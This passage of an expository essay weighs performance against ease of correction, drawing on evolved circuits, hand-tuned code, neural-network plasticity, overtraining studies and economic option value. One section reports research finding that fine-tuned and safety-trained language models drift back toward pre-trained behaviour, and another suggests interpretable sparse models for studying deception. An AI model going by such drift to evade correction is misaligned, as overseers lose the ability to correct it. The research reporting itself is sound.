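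A penalty on gates rewards a circuit for using one gate in two jobs. A penalty on connections can have the opposite effect, because it discourages the extra links that this sharing needs. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks under a score that rewarded performance and penalised connections. These networks were significantly more modular than networks evolved for performance alone, and adapted to new conditions more easily. The people who set the score can therefore sometimes make optimisation separate parts without asking for modularity directly.

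Changing the goal doesn't always produce modules either. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks of hosts and parasites whose targets kept alternating. Modularity didn't increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest. When modules do evolve, they help only with some goals. A circuit with a block for *x* XOR *y* has a head start on other goals that use *x* XOR *y*, but not on one that compares *x* with *z*.

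### A circuit that relied on its chip

In a simulation, a gate does only what it is defined to do. A real gate also gives off heat, draws current and affects the components next to it, and a search can use these effects. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a chip in an experiment first published in 1996.

The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of cells that people can rewire by loading a string of bits. The experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a signal that repeated 1,000 times a second from one that repeated 10,000 times a second. It had no clock, and each cell passed on a signal within a few nanoseconds, so it had to tell apart periods far longer than any delay in its components. Many people thought this was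 impossible. Starting from 50 random strings, the computer tested each circuit on the chip, favoured the better ones as parents, and repeated this for 5,000 generations. After two to three weeks, it had a circuit whose output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

To find the cells that mattered, Thompson then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and checked whether the circuit still worked. It did with all but 32 of the 100 cells fixed at the same time. Some of the 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked much worse when Thompson fixed one of them. He suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. An engineer working from the wiring diagram would have removed them as useless.

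The circuit also depended on temperature. During the search the chip stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. At 23.5 °C and at 43 °C, its output was no longer steady.

To test how much the circuit depended on its exact location, Thompson loaded the final population into a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit in the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the population again included a perfect one. Thompson expected that the circuit might also fail on another chip of the same type, but this test used only one chip, so it doesn't show how large that loss would have been.

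An engineer could hardly have repaired this circuit by hand, but the search could be rerun quickly. At five seconds per test, 100 generations of 50 circuits take about seven hours. Thompson also still had the other 49 circuits, which helped because one of them was nearly right for the new region. To prevent the problem, he planned to test every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would then score badly, although circuits could still rely on anything that all ten chips had in common.

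### The Story of Mel

Human programmers have used the same kinds of tricks. *The Story of Mel*, which Ed Nather posted on the discussion network Usenet in 1983, is about Mel, a programmer at the computer maker Royal McBee. The company's machines stored programs on a rotating drum, and Mel placed each instruction where it would reach the reading head just as the machine needed it. He also used instructions as data. If an "add" instruction happened to have the right numerical value, he multiplied by it instead of using space to store a separate number.

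Mel wrote a blackjack program to show to customers. The sales staff wanted a switch that would let the customer win, but Mel got the test backwards, so the switch made the program win every time. He refused to change it. After Mel left the company, Nather's boss asked him to find the test and reverse it.

Nather found a loop with no visible exit and took two weeks to work out how the program left it. On each pass, the program added one to the memory address inside one of its own instructions. Mel had put the data at the very top of memory, so after the last item the address overflowed. The extra digit carried into the part of the instruction that specifies the operation, turning the instruction into a jump to address zero, where Mel had put the next step. Moving the data or lengthening the address would have broken the program. Nather was so impressed that he stopped looking for the faulty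 test and told his boss he couldn't find it.

This is an admirer's anecdote. The error was a single reversed test, which a programmer could fix within minutes in clearly written code, but the tricks had made it hard to find.

Such tricks do less harm if programmers use them only where the gain is large. Donald Knuth advised in *Structured Programming with go to Statements* (1974) that programmers should forget about small efficiencies about 97% of the time, but shouldn't pass up the opportunities in the critical 3%. They should find that 3% by measurement, because they often guess wrong about which parts are slow. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds to run and spends 80 of them in 3% of its code. Doubling the speed of that 3% cuts the total to 60 seconds. Doubling the speed of everything else cuts it only to 90, and may leave 97% of the code hard to change.

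### Keeping an editable source

Mel could have got much of the same speed without placing every instruction by hand. The newer of his two machines had an optimising assembler, a program that chose the positions on the drum for him. According to Nather, Mel rejected it because he wouldn't know where it put things and would have had to store his numbers separately.

Today most programmers leave this work to a *compiler*, which translates the source code they write into instructions for the machine. An optimising compiler can copy the code of one module into another, use the same storage for several values in turn, and reorder the steps. The resulting instructions may be highly integral, but programmers rarely need to edit them. They correct the source, where the parts are still separate and named, and recompile.

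In 1972, Parnas recognised that his modular design would run much more slowly than the conventional one if the program made a normal subroutine call for every character. He proposed a tool that would let programmers write separate modules but merge their code where that was faster, and he recommended keeping the original version alongside the merged one. Knuth made a similar proposal two years later. A programmer would write a clear program, tell the computer which transformations to apply to make it fast, and keep both the program and the list of transformations for whoever had to maintain it.

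The same approach can work for physical products. Ulrich describes how a factory could make the integral trailer with computer-controlled machines that roll metal plates to the required curve and cut slots along any path. These machines need no special tooling and little setup time, so the factory can make many versions of the trailer economically. To make the spring stiffer, an engineer changes the cutting instructions, although somebody still has to work out how the new slots affect the shell's strength. Similarly, the Dutch planners used software to generate a whole new timetable instead of moving trains one at a time.

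People can often have a solution that both performs well and is easy to correct if they have a good source and can quickly regenerate the solution from it. The most basic obstacle is that there may be no readable source. Thompson's 1,800 bits record how to set each cell, but not why. The closest thing to a source is the search program and the test that scored the circuits. Someone can edit the test and search again, but the new circuit may work in a completely different way, so what they learned about the old one may no longer apply.

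Regenerating the optimised version may also take too long for someone who needs an answer within minutes, such as a train dispatcher. Testing can take longer than the search, because a small edit to the source may change the optimised version in many places.

A source can also go out of date. Suppose an engineer fixes an urgent fault directly in the running program, but nobody makes the same fix in the source. The next time someone compiles the program, the fault comes back. After many such repairs, the running version may be the only accurate record of what the program should do, and people become reluctant to replace it.

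Even a perfect new version doesn't correct copies already in use. A manufacturer can change the drawings for a motorcycle casing in an afternoon, but still has to recall the motorcycles it has sold. Users may also depend on details of the old version that its makers considered accidental.

Finally, the automatic method may not perform well enough. Mel's hand-placed programs ran faster than those from the assembler, and programmers still write small, critical pieces of code by hand when a compiler's version is too slow. They can make this code easier to correct by keeping a plain version of each piece next to the fast one. The next programmer can read the plain version to see what the code is for, and can run both versions on the same inputs to check that they still agree after a correction.

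## When more training makes a neural network harder to change

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a *weight*. A training program starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. As with Thompson's evolved circuit, there is no readable source to edit, only the training data and the training program. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, report that developers who want to add a lot of new data usually discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. Retraining a large language model this way can cost millions of dollars in computation each time.

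Continuing to train an existing network costs less than training a new one. Developers first *pre-train* a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. They then *fine-tune* it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as following instructions. Fine-tuning can also correct a behaviour that turned out to be wrong. *Plasticity* is a network's ability to learn from new data.

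Longer pre-training usually produces a better model, but it could make later corrections harder. The model might learn the new behaviour badly, learn it but lose other abilities, or learn it but revert to the old behaviour after further training for another purpose. Most experiments measure only one or two of these problems, but a network can avoid one and still have another. For example, a model that learns new behaviours quickly may also lose its earlier abilities quickly.

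### Learning something new

Psychologists showed around 2000 that neural networks can lose plasticity, and Dohare and colleagues tested this on modern ones. They used ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs, to make a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy would mean that the network was getting worse at learning. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, a much simpler kind that can only add up its weighted inputs.

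In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. After each addition, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same kinds. At first, its earlier training made the older network more accurate. This advantage began to disappear after 40 kinds, and at 100 kinds the older network's accuracy was 5% lower than the new one's. Forgetting did not cause this drop, because the older network kept practising the old kinds.

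A neural network can lose plasticity even when the task stays the same. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk on a floor with constant friction, and its performance improved for about 3 million time steps, then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed at every attempt. However, the data it learned from still changed during training, because that data depended on how the robot walked.

As these networks lost plasticity, many of their units became *dormant* (almost never active), and others came to duplicate one another. Such a network has plenty of spare capacity that training can no longer use. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, adds one step to standard training. It scores each unit by how strongly the unit affects the next layer, and occasionally gives one of the least useful units new random incoming weights. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero,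 so the new unit can't disturb what the network already does, and protects it from another reset until it has had time to learn. In a layer of 512 units, this replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

With this change, the image networks kept their plasticity for as long as the experiments lasted. They also performed better than the standard networks, so the standard networks were not on the performance–correctability frontier. A penalty on large weights also preserved plasticity in several of the tests, but it made the weights in the robot's network so small that the robot couldn't settle on a good way of walking.

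Few people want to correct a network 2,000 times, and Dohare and colleagues say that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. Their networks were also small compared with language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested eight language models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights), not counting the parameters that only represent the vocabulary. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and then started again with English. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how quickly it improved, and discarded the copy.

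Practice in other languages helped at first, and it helped the larger models more. The 314-million-parameter model became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese than it had been after the first cycle, on a measure that averages the loss over the whole Vietnamese run. The 53-million-parameter model gained only 0.5%. Eventually every model got worse. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The researchers estimated the number of language blocks, *T*, before a model with *P* parameters starts to decline as

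*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269.

According to this formula, doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. A model with 1 billion parameters would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. Developers already train models of about that size for longer than this. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. But the largest model in the experiment was less than a twentieth the size of Llama-3-8B, and the formula doesn't predict how severe the decline becomes.

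Plasticity also declined in three of the smaller models when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for dormant units, growing weights and other changes inside the networks. These often appeared as plasticity fell, but none tracked the decline in every model.

Larger models often need fewer examples to learn a new task. The Vietnamese results fit this, since the larger models benefited more, and for longer, from the languages they already knew. A large, well-trained model may therefore be the easiest to teach a single correction, even if it would eventually lose its plasticity.

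### Losing old abilities

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning affects a model's other abilities, using published copies of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B saved at different points in pre-training. Before fine-tuning, a copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did better on every test than one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations for teaching models to be helpful, the longer-trained copy scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did no better than a copy pre-trained on half as many tokens (1.5 trillion).

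They call this *catastrophic overtraining*. It depends on what the model learns next. When they taught the same copies to answer questions about images, longer pre-training kept improving the new skill but caused greater losses in some old ones. It also seems to depend on model size, because they did not find it in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

The later published copies of OLMo-1B had trained on more tokens, but also with smaller steps. This is because developers usually reduce the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each training step, as pre-training goes on. To remove the difference in step size, Springer and colleagues pre-trained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and brought the learning rate down to zero in every run. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more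 damage to models that had trained for longer, and so did fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate.

A smaller learning rate during fine-tuning limits the damage, but it can stop the model from learning the new task well. In tests on 30-million-parameter models, each of six new tasks used the learning rate that gave the best result on that task. Enough pre-training still made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting ordinary web text after four of the tasks, and worse at the new task itself in two.

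A simple model explains how this can happen. A two-layer linear network picks up the patterns in its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the loss by σ². But noise can then distort the weights that hold the pattern, which adds 2*d*γ²σ to the expected loss, where *d* is the width of the network and γ is the size of the noise. The total change in the loss is

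2*d*γ²σ − σ².

Suppose 2*d*γ² is 1. A pattern of strength 5 reduces the loss by 25 and adds 5 in noise damage, so it is worth learning. A pattern of strength 0.5 reduces the loss by only 0.25 and adds 0.5 in noise damage, so learning it makes the network worse if noise is later added to the weights, even though it improves the unaltered network. Longer training learns weaker patterns, so at some point it starts to make the altered network worse. Real language models are not linear, and fine-tuning isn't random noise, but the small-scale experiments show the same effect.

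Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, reproduced the increase in forgetting and think the falling learning rate drives it more than the number of tokens does. Their argument relies on the difference between sharp and flat peaks, except that the peaks become valleys because training looks for the lowest loss. Suppose the loss near the bottom of a valley is ½λ*x*², where *x* is the distance from the bottom and λ is the curvature. One step of ordinary training with learning rate η changes *x* to (1 − ηλ)*x*. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by so much that the distance grows, and the network leaves the valley. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 2,000 if the learning rate is 0.001, or below 20,000 if developers reduce the rate to 0.0001. Later fine-tuning with larger steps is then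 likely to knock the network out of the narrow valley where it settled.

Rofin and colleagues note that nobody has proved that this limit applies to language models, which use more complicated training methods. But they checked the prediction on two models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and reduced it only near the end. They estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

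This is good evidence that the learning rate matters, though Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved that it causes the sharpness. The number of tokens may also matter. All of Springer's small models finished with a learning rate of zero, yet the ones trained for longer were more fragile. But a longer run also spends more steps at low learning rates, so that experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the number of tokens from that of the learning rate.

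The falling learning rate probably can't explain the Vietnamese results, because those models trained at a constant rate apart from a short warm-up for each language. The two effects also seem to differ in kind, since Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as quicker both to learn new things and to forget old ones, whereas the models in the Vietnamese experiment became slower to learn. But Rofin and colleagues measured learning by the loss on the fine-tuning examples, and a model can fit those well without doing well on new ones.

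If sharpness causes the forgetting, developers can reduce forgetting by pre-training differently. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of steering pre-training towards flatter valleys: a method that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, a higher learning rate, and a shorter period of lowering that rate at the end. These cut forgetting by up to 80% in models with 20 to 150 million parameters. A short extra phase of training with the first method also helped an existing 1-billion-parameter model. It lost 31% less performance after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 40% less after its weights were stored at lower precision to save memory.

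Developers can also use stronger *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes an experiment with nine versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, pre-trained with three levels of weight decay and three learning rates and then fine-tuned on six sets of reasoning problems. At every learning rate, versions with stronger weight decay performed better after fine-tuning. The version that scored best before fine-tuning did not always score best afterwards. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, stronger weight decay can increase pre-training loss, so developers give up some performance in the base model to get one that is easier to adapt.

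### Slipping back

A correction can succeed at first and then fade. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pre-training. They use "resist" to mean a statistical tendency in training, which doesn't require the model to have goals or act to protect them.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model in three equal stages, saved a copy after each stage, and collected answers from each copy. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers was easier, with a lower loss in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. For example, when they trained the second copy of Llama2-7B on the first copy's answers to general instructions, the loss was 0.159, compared with 0.202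 when they trained the first copy on the second's answers. In some comparisons the difference was tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different answers, so some of the gap may exist only because the earlier answers were easier to predict.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B, on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, and then on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They gave the models the first few words of a review and counted how often the completed review was positive. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews started with the highest scores, but their scores fell fastest during the negative training and ended up below those of models trained on fewer. The scores levelled off after the initial drop. Starting higher wouldn't by itself explain why these models finished lower. Ji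 and colleagues found the same pattern with safety training.

The paper explains this by the amount of data behind each behaviour. It treats a language model as a compressor of its training data with limited capacity. According to its theorem, when the model is trained on new data, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pre-training data is 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the fit to the fine-tuning data changes about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pre-training data. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same pull.

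But the theorem treats the model as if it had learned all the data together, whereas fine-tuning comes last and may therefore have more influence. The theorem also depends on an assumption about how often different pieces of text occur, which Ji and colleagues list as the main limitation of their theory.

In Ji's tests, fine-tuned behaviour faded faster in larger models, across Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also faded faster in copies of TinyLlama, a small model, that had more pre-training, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. OLMo-1B showed overtraining over much the same range of tokens. The TinyLlama and OLMo-1B results might have the same cause, since a sharper model should change more in response to any later training, whether that training damages an old ability or a recent correction. The effect of size is harder to explain this way, because larger models were less prone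 to overtraining in Springer's tests but lost their fine-tuned behaviour faster in Ji's.

In Ji's experiments, a few thousand positive reviews were enough to change a model's style, and far fewer negative ones quickly pushed its scores down again. The results therefore don't show that a well-trained model is hard to change in the short term. The difficulty is making a correction that survives the next round of training. Developers can test whether old corrections have survived by repeating their checks each time they fine-tune the model for something else.

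### Entanglement

A correction can also have side effects because the parts of a trained system depend on one another. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this *entanglement*. The paper, written some years before large language models, discusses prediction systems that combine many separate inputs.

Suppose a shop predicts rainfall by averaging two forecasts. One is always 4 millimetres too high and the other 4 millimetres too low, so the average is right. An engineer then corrects the first forecast. This makes the shop's predictions worse, because the average is now 2 millimetres too low. If the engineer retrains the system, it can learn to ignore the second forecast, but then correcting one input has changed how the system uses the other.

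Sculley and colleagues summarise this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Changing the typical values of one input, or adding or removing an input, can change how much the system relies on all the others. This can happen whether engineers retrain the whole system at once or let it adapt continuously.

The same problem affects the weights of a language model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight can take part in many *circuits*, groups of connected units that carry out a task together, and contribute differently to each. This limits *model editing*, which means changing a few chosen weights directly instead of retraining the model. A weight that serves only one circuit can be changed without affecting the others, like the bed of Ulrich's modular trailer. But if a weight serves twenty circuits, an edit that corrects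 one behaviour may disturb nineteen others. The person making the edit can test the behaviours they think of, but has no list of the circuits that use the weight.

### Training networks that people can inspect

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this tangle from forming. They trained small language models on Python code, using the *transformer* design common to current language models, and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each unit had few connections, so the network couldn't easily spread one concept over many units or use one unit for many concepts.

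To see whether this made the models easier to understand, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping the loss on that task below a fixed level, which left the circuit for the task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, *dense* models with the same overall loss. When the researchers disabled only the units in a circuit, performance on its task fell sharply, so the rest of the network couldn't compensate.

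The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that in a very long list the average would become too weak, and the network would close a nested list with too few brackets. When they tested this, the network did make the mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The readable structure helped people find an error they might otherwise have missed, which is the first step in correcting it.

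A sparse model also shows how far an edit might spread. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which the circuit uses. Someone who altered one of those parts would need to check the behaviours that depend on the other 32. The parts of the nesting circuit have 283 connections in total. Both sets are small enough for a person to go through. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests single weights instead of whole circuits, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Permanent corrections to a sparse model seem likely to cause fewer side effects, but neither project measured this.

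Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. Better software could reduce the difference, but they don't expect sparse models ever to come close to the efficiency of dense ones.

For a network of a given total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller and the model less capable. This is a frontier like the one for timetables, with ease of understanding in place of correctability. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same moved the frontier outwards, making the model both more capable and easier to understand. So far, the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the small models, circuits for harder tasks included units that did several jobs at once.

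Because sparse models are expensive, Gao and colleagues also looked for a way to use them without replacing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* that translate each model's activity into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge. As intended, the dense model became much more likely to end double-quoted text with a single mark. A second test, on a different choice of punctuation, had a weaker effect. They suggest training a sparse partner for a dense model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, where understanding the model might justify the expense.

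## What the ability to change course is worth

Few people would choose a model that needs hundreds of times more computation just because they can read its circuits. Keeping a solution correctable usually takes a smaller sacrifice than that, but it always means accepting a definite loss now for a saving that may never come. Economists have raised this problem since the 1920s, often using factories as the example.

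### Stigler's two plants

In 1939 the economist George Stigler considered how a firm should choose a plant when demand for its product varies. In his view, a plant that is certain to make X units a week will surely make them more cheaply than a flexible plant designed to perform passably at any output from X/2 to 2X (quoted in Weiss, 2001, *Flexibility and Competition in U.S. Food Manufacturing Industries*).

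Suppose a specialised plant costs 100 + 4(*q* − 10)² a week to make *q* units, and a flexible plant costs 110 + (*q* − 10)². At 10 units a week the specialised plant is cheaper by 10, but moving away from that output adds four times as much to its cost as to the flexible plant's. If demand is 10 + *s* in half the weeks and 10 − *s* in the other half, the specialised plant costs 100 + 4*s*² a week on average and the flexible one 110 + *s*². The flexible plant is cheaper on average when 3*s*² exceeds 10, or when *s* is above about 1.8.

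| Swing in demand, *s* | Specialised plant | Flexible plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 110 |
| 1 | 104 | 111 |
| 2 | 116 | 114 |
| 3 | 136 | 119 |

Demand averages 10 units in every row, so a manager who plans for the average week always chooses the specialised plant, even when the flexible one costs less over the year.

Stigler assumed that the firm knows all its future demands. *The Role of Flexibility in the Design, Acquisition, and Use of Durable Inputs* (Lev, 1984) reviews later work that relaxed this assumption. In 1959 William Baumol replaced the known demands with probabilities and got the same result, as long as the firm learns each period's demand before deciding how much to make. In 1968 Clement Tisdell showed that a firm that must decide before learning the demand should prefer a less flexible plant. In the example, such a firm would make 10 units every week, so a flexible plant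 would cost it an extra 10 for flexibility it never uses.

Lev also noticed that Stigler had assumed, without saying so, that both plants are cheapest per unit at the same output. Stigler measured flexibility by how gently the cost per unit rises on either side of its lowest point. If the two plants reach their lowest points at different outputs, wider swings in demand can favour the plant that this measure ranks as less flexible. Total cost, used in the example above, is a safer measure because, if average demand stays the same, wider swings always favour the plant whose total cost curve bends less.

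A little evidence suggests that firms choose plants this way. Weiss estimated how steeply the cost of one more unit rises with output in 299 American manufacturing industries between 1962 and 1989. That cost rose less steeply in food manufacturing than elsewhere, possibly because perishable food is expensive to store. A dairy has to produce more to meet a busy week, whereas a furniture maker can draw on its warehouse. The difference was small, though, and the paper is an unfinished conference draft.

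### A rule for corrections

Stigler's flexible plant can handle a busy week without being changed, much as spare minutes in a timetable absorb a delay. Lev calls this *use flexibility* and distinguishes it from *adjustment flexibility*, the ease of changing the resources themselves. The planning researcher Jonathan Rosenhead illustrated the difference with a hospital. Movable inner walls let staff care for different patients in the same building, while an easily altered outer structure makes the building itself easier to change. A hospital may have to choose between the two, because money spent on a more versatile building is hard to recover if the hospital later needs a different one.

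Correction cost is a matter of adjustment flexibility, and a similar calculation shows how much performance it is worth giving up to reduce it. Suppose people can choose between an optimised solution and a more correctable one that performs worse by Δ over its lifetime. Either has an error with probability *p*, and people notice an existing error with probability *d*. Correcting it costs *K*opt in the optimised solution and *K*cor in the correctable one. An error that nobody corrects does harm *H*. The expected costs are then

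optimised: *p*[*d* *K*opt + (1 − *d*)*H*]

correctable: Δ + *p*[*d* *K*cor + (1 − *d*)*H*].

The harm from unnoticed errors is the same in both lines, so it cancels. The correctable solution is better if

Δ < *p* · *d* · (*K*opt − *K*cor).

With Δ = 5, *K*opt = 60 and *K*cor = 10, the correctable solution saves 50 each time people notice an error, so the two solutions break even when *p* · *d* is 0.1. This happens, for example, if one solution in five has an error and people notice half of the errors, or if one in ten has an error and people notice them all.

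If people never notice errors, *d* is zero and they should not give up any performance to make correction easier. The economist Rasmusen makes the related point that being able to abandon an unprofitable business policy is valuable, but random fluctuations in cash flow make it harder to learn when to do so. A company with erratic sales may therefore gain less from an easily reversible policy than a company with steady sales would.

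The rule assumes that correcting a noticed error is always better than living with it. If *H* is only 40, the owner of the optimised solution will leave the error alone, because fixing it costs 60. The correctable solution then saves 30 per noticed error instead of 50, so it is worth having only if *p* · *d* is at least about 0.17. If *H* is below 10, nobody corrects the error in either solution.

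It also assumes that people are equally likely to notice an error in both designs, which is often false. Readable circuits make some errors easier to notice, while spare minutes in a timetable can hide them. Suppose *H* is 200, *p* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.5. Easier correction then saves only 2.5, which doesn't justify a loss of 5. But if the correctable design also raises the chance of noticing an error to 0.7, the total saving is 6.3. If it lowers that chance to 0.4, the total saving is 0.6.

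Monitoring is also worth more when correction is cheap. With the same numbers, noticing one more error saves 140 in the optimised solution and 190 in the correctable one.

### Waiting to decide

People can also avoid a costly correction by delaying a decision until they know more. *Option value* is the value of being able to delay. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) work out its consequences for irreversible projects.

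Suppose a dam in a wild valley would bring a net benefit of 10 in its first decade. After that, it will be either 60 better or 50 worse than leaving the valley wild, with equal probability. Building now has an expected value of 10 + 5 = 15, so a planner who looks only at averages will build. But a planner who waits ten years and learns which case is true can build in the good case and leave the valley wild in the bad one. Waiting gives up the first 10 but has an expected value of 30, half of 60.

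Waiting is better in this example because the town can't remove the dam, not because the planner dislikes risk. If the town could remove it for free, building at once would be worth 40, since the town would get the first decade's benefit and still avoid the loss.

The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If the planner expected to learn nothing by waiting, waiting would only mean building the dam ten years late, and would be worth 5. With learning, waiting is worth 30, so the quasi-option value is 25. This value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

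Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions more often than they should, which is called the *irreversibility effect*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests.

The value of waiting depends on what people will learn. If a study of the valley will be right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 19, which is still more than the 15 from building now. If it will be right only 70% of the time, waiting is worth 13.5, and the town should build at once.

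Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. If people can learn only by building, waiting teaches them nothing, and a small trial may be better than either waiting or building the whole project. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some conclusions about option value change when people can choose how much to develop.

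Waiting may also have irreversible effects. Suppose a government is deciding whether to make power stations install filters. If it waits, the pollution may destroy a lake for good, but if it acts, the power stations spend money on equipment with no other use. Acting and waiting therefore each have option value, and the government has to compare the two instead of assuming that delay is the cautious choice.

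### Measuring flexibility

People need a way to compare sets of options before they can say that one choice leaves more options open than another. Rosenhead proposed counting the acceptable options that remain after a choice and dividing by the number there were before. If a 14-year-old's choice of school subjects leaves six of eight acceptable careers within reach, it scores 0.75. Lev objects that this treats all eight careers as equally good and equally likely.

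Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, instead compared the costs of switching, ignoring the option of carrying on unchanged at no cost. Suppose workshop A can switch to making tables at a cost of 2 or chairs at a cost of 3, while workshop B can switch to tables for 4 or chairs for 6. Whatever the budget, A can switch to everything that B can. If that holds under all conditions that might arise, A is more flexible by their definition. But if B could switch to chairs for 1, neither workshop would be more flexible. Designers often face this case, since the parts that make one correction easy may get in the way of another.

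Jones and Ostroy relate the value of flexibility to how much information people expect to receive. In an all-or-nothing choice such as the dam, anyone who expects to learn more should keep more options open. This does not always hold when people can choose how much to commit.

Expecting to learn something can be a reason to do more of what can't be undone, such as eating grain. A family has 100 sacks of grain, which it can eat this year or save for seed, and it wants to eat the same amount this year and next. It has two fields. One will flood and yield nothing, and the other will yield twice what the family sows there. If the family expects no forecast of which field will flood, it plans to sow half its seed in each and harvest as much as it sowed, so it eats 50 sacks now and saves 50. If it expects a forecast before sowing, it plans to sow everything in the dry field and harvest twice what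 it sowed, so it eats about 67 sacks now and saves 33, which will grow to about 67.

In 1980, Larry Epstein gave a general test for whether people should keep more options open when they expect better information. It depends on how much a little more flexibility now would add to the best result they can expect later, given what they will believe by then. Better information makes those later beliefs more varied. If the added value is a convex function of beliefs, this variation raises its average, so people should keep more options open. If it is concave, they should keep fewer, and if it is neither, the test gives no answer.

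*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. It holds when information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility, but fails when people, like the family with the grain, are very unwilling to accept less now for more later.

### Modules as separate options

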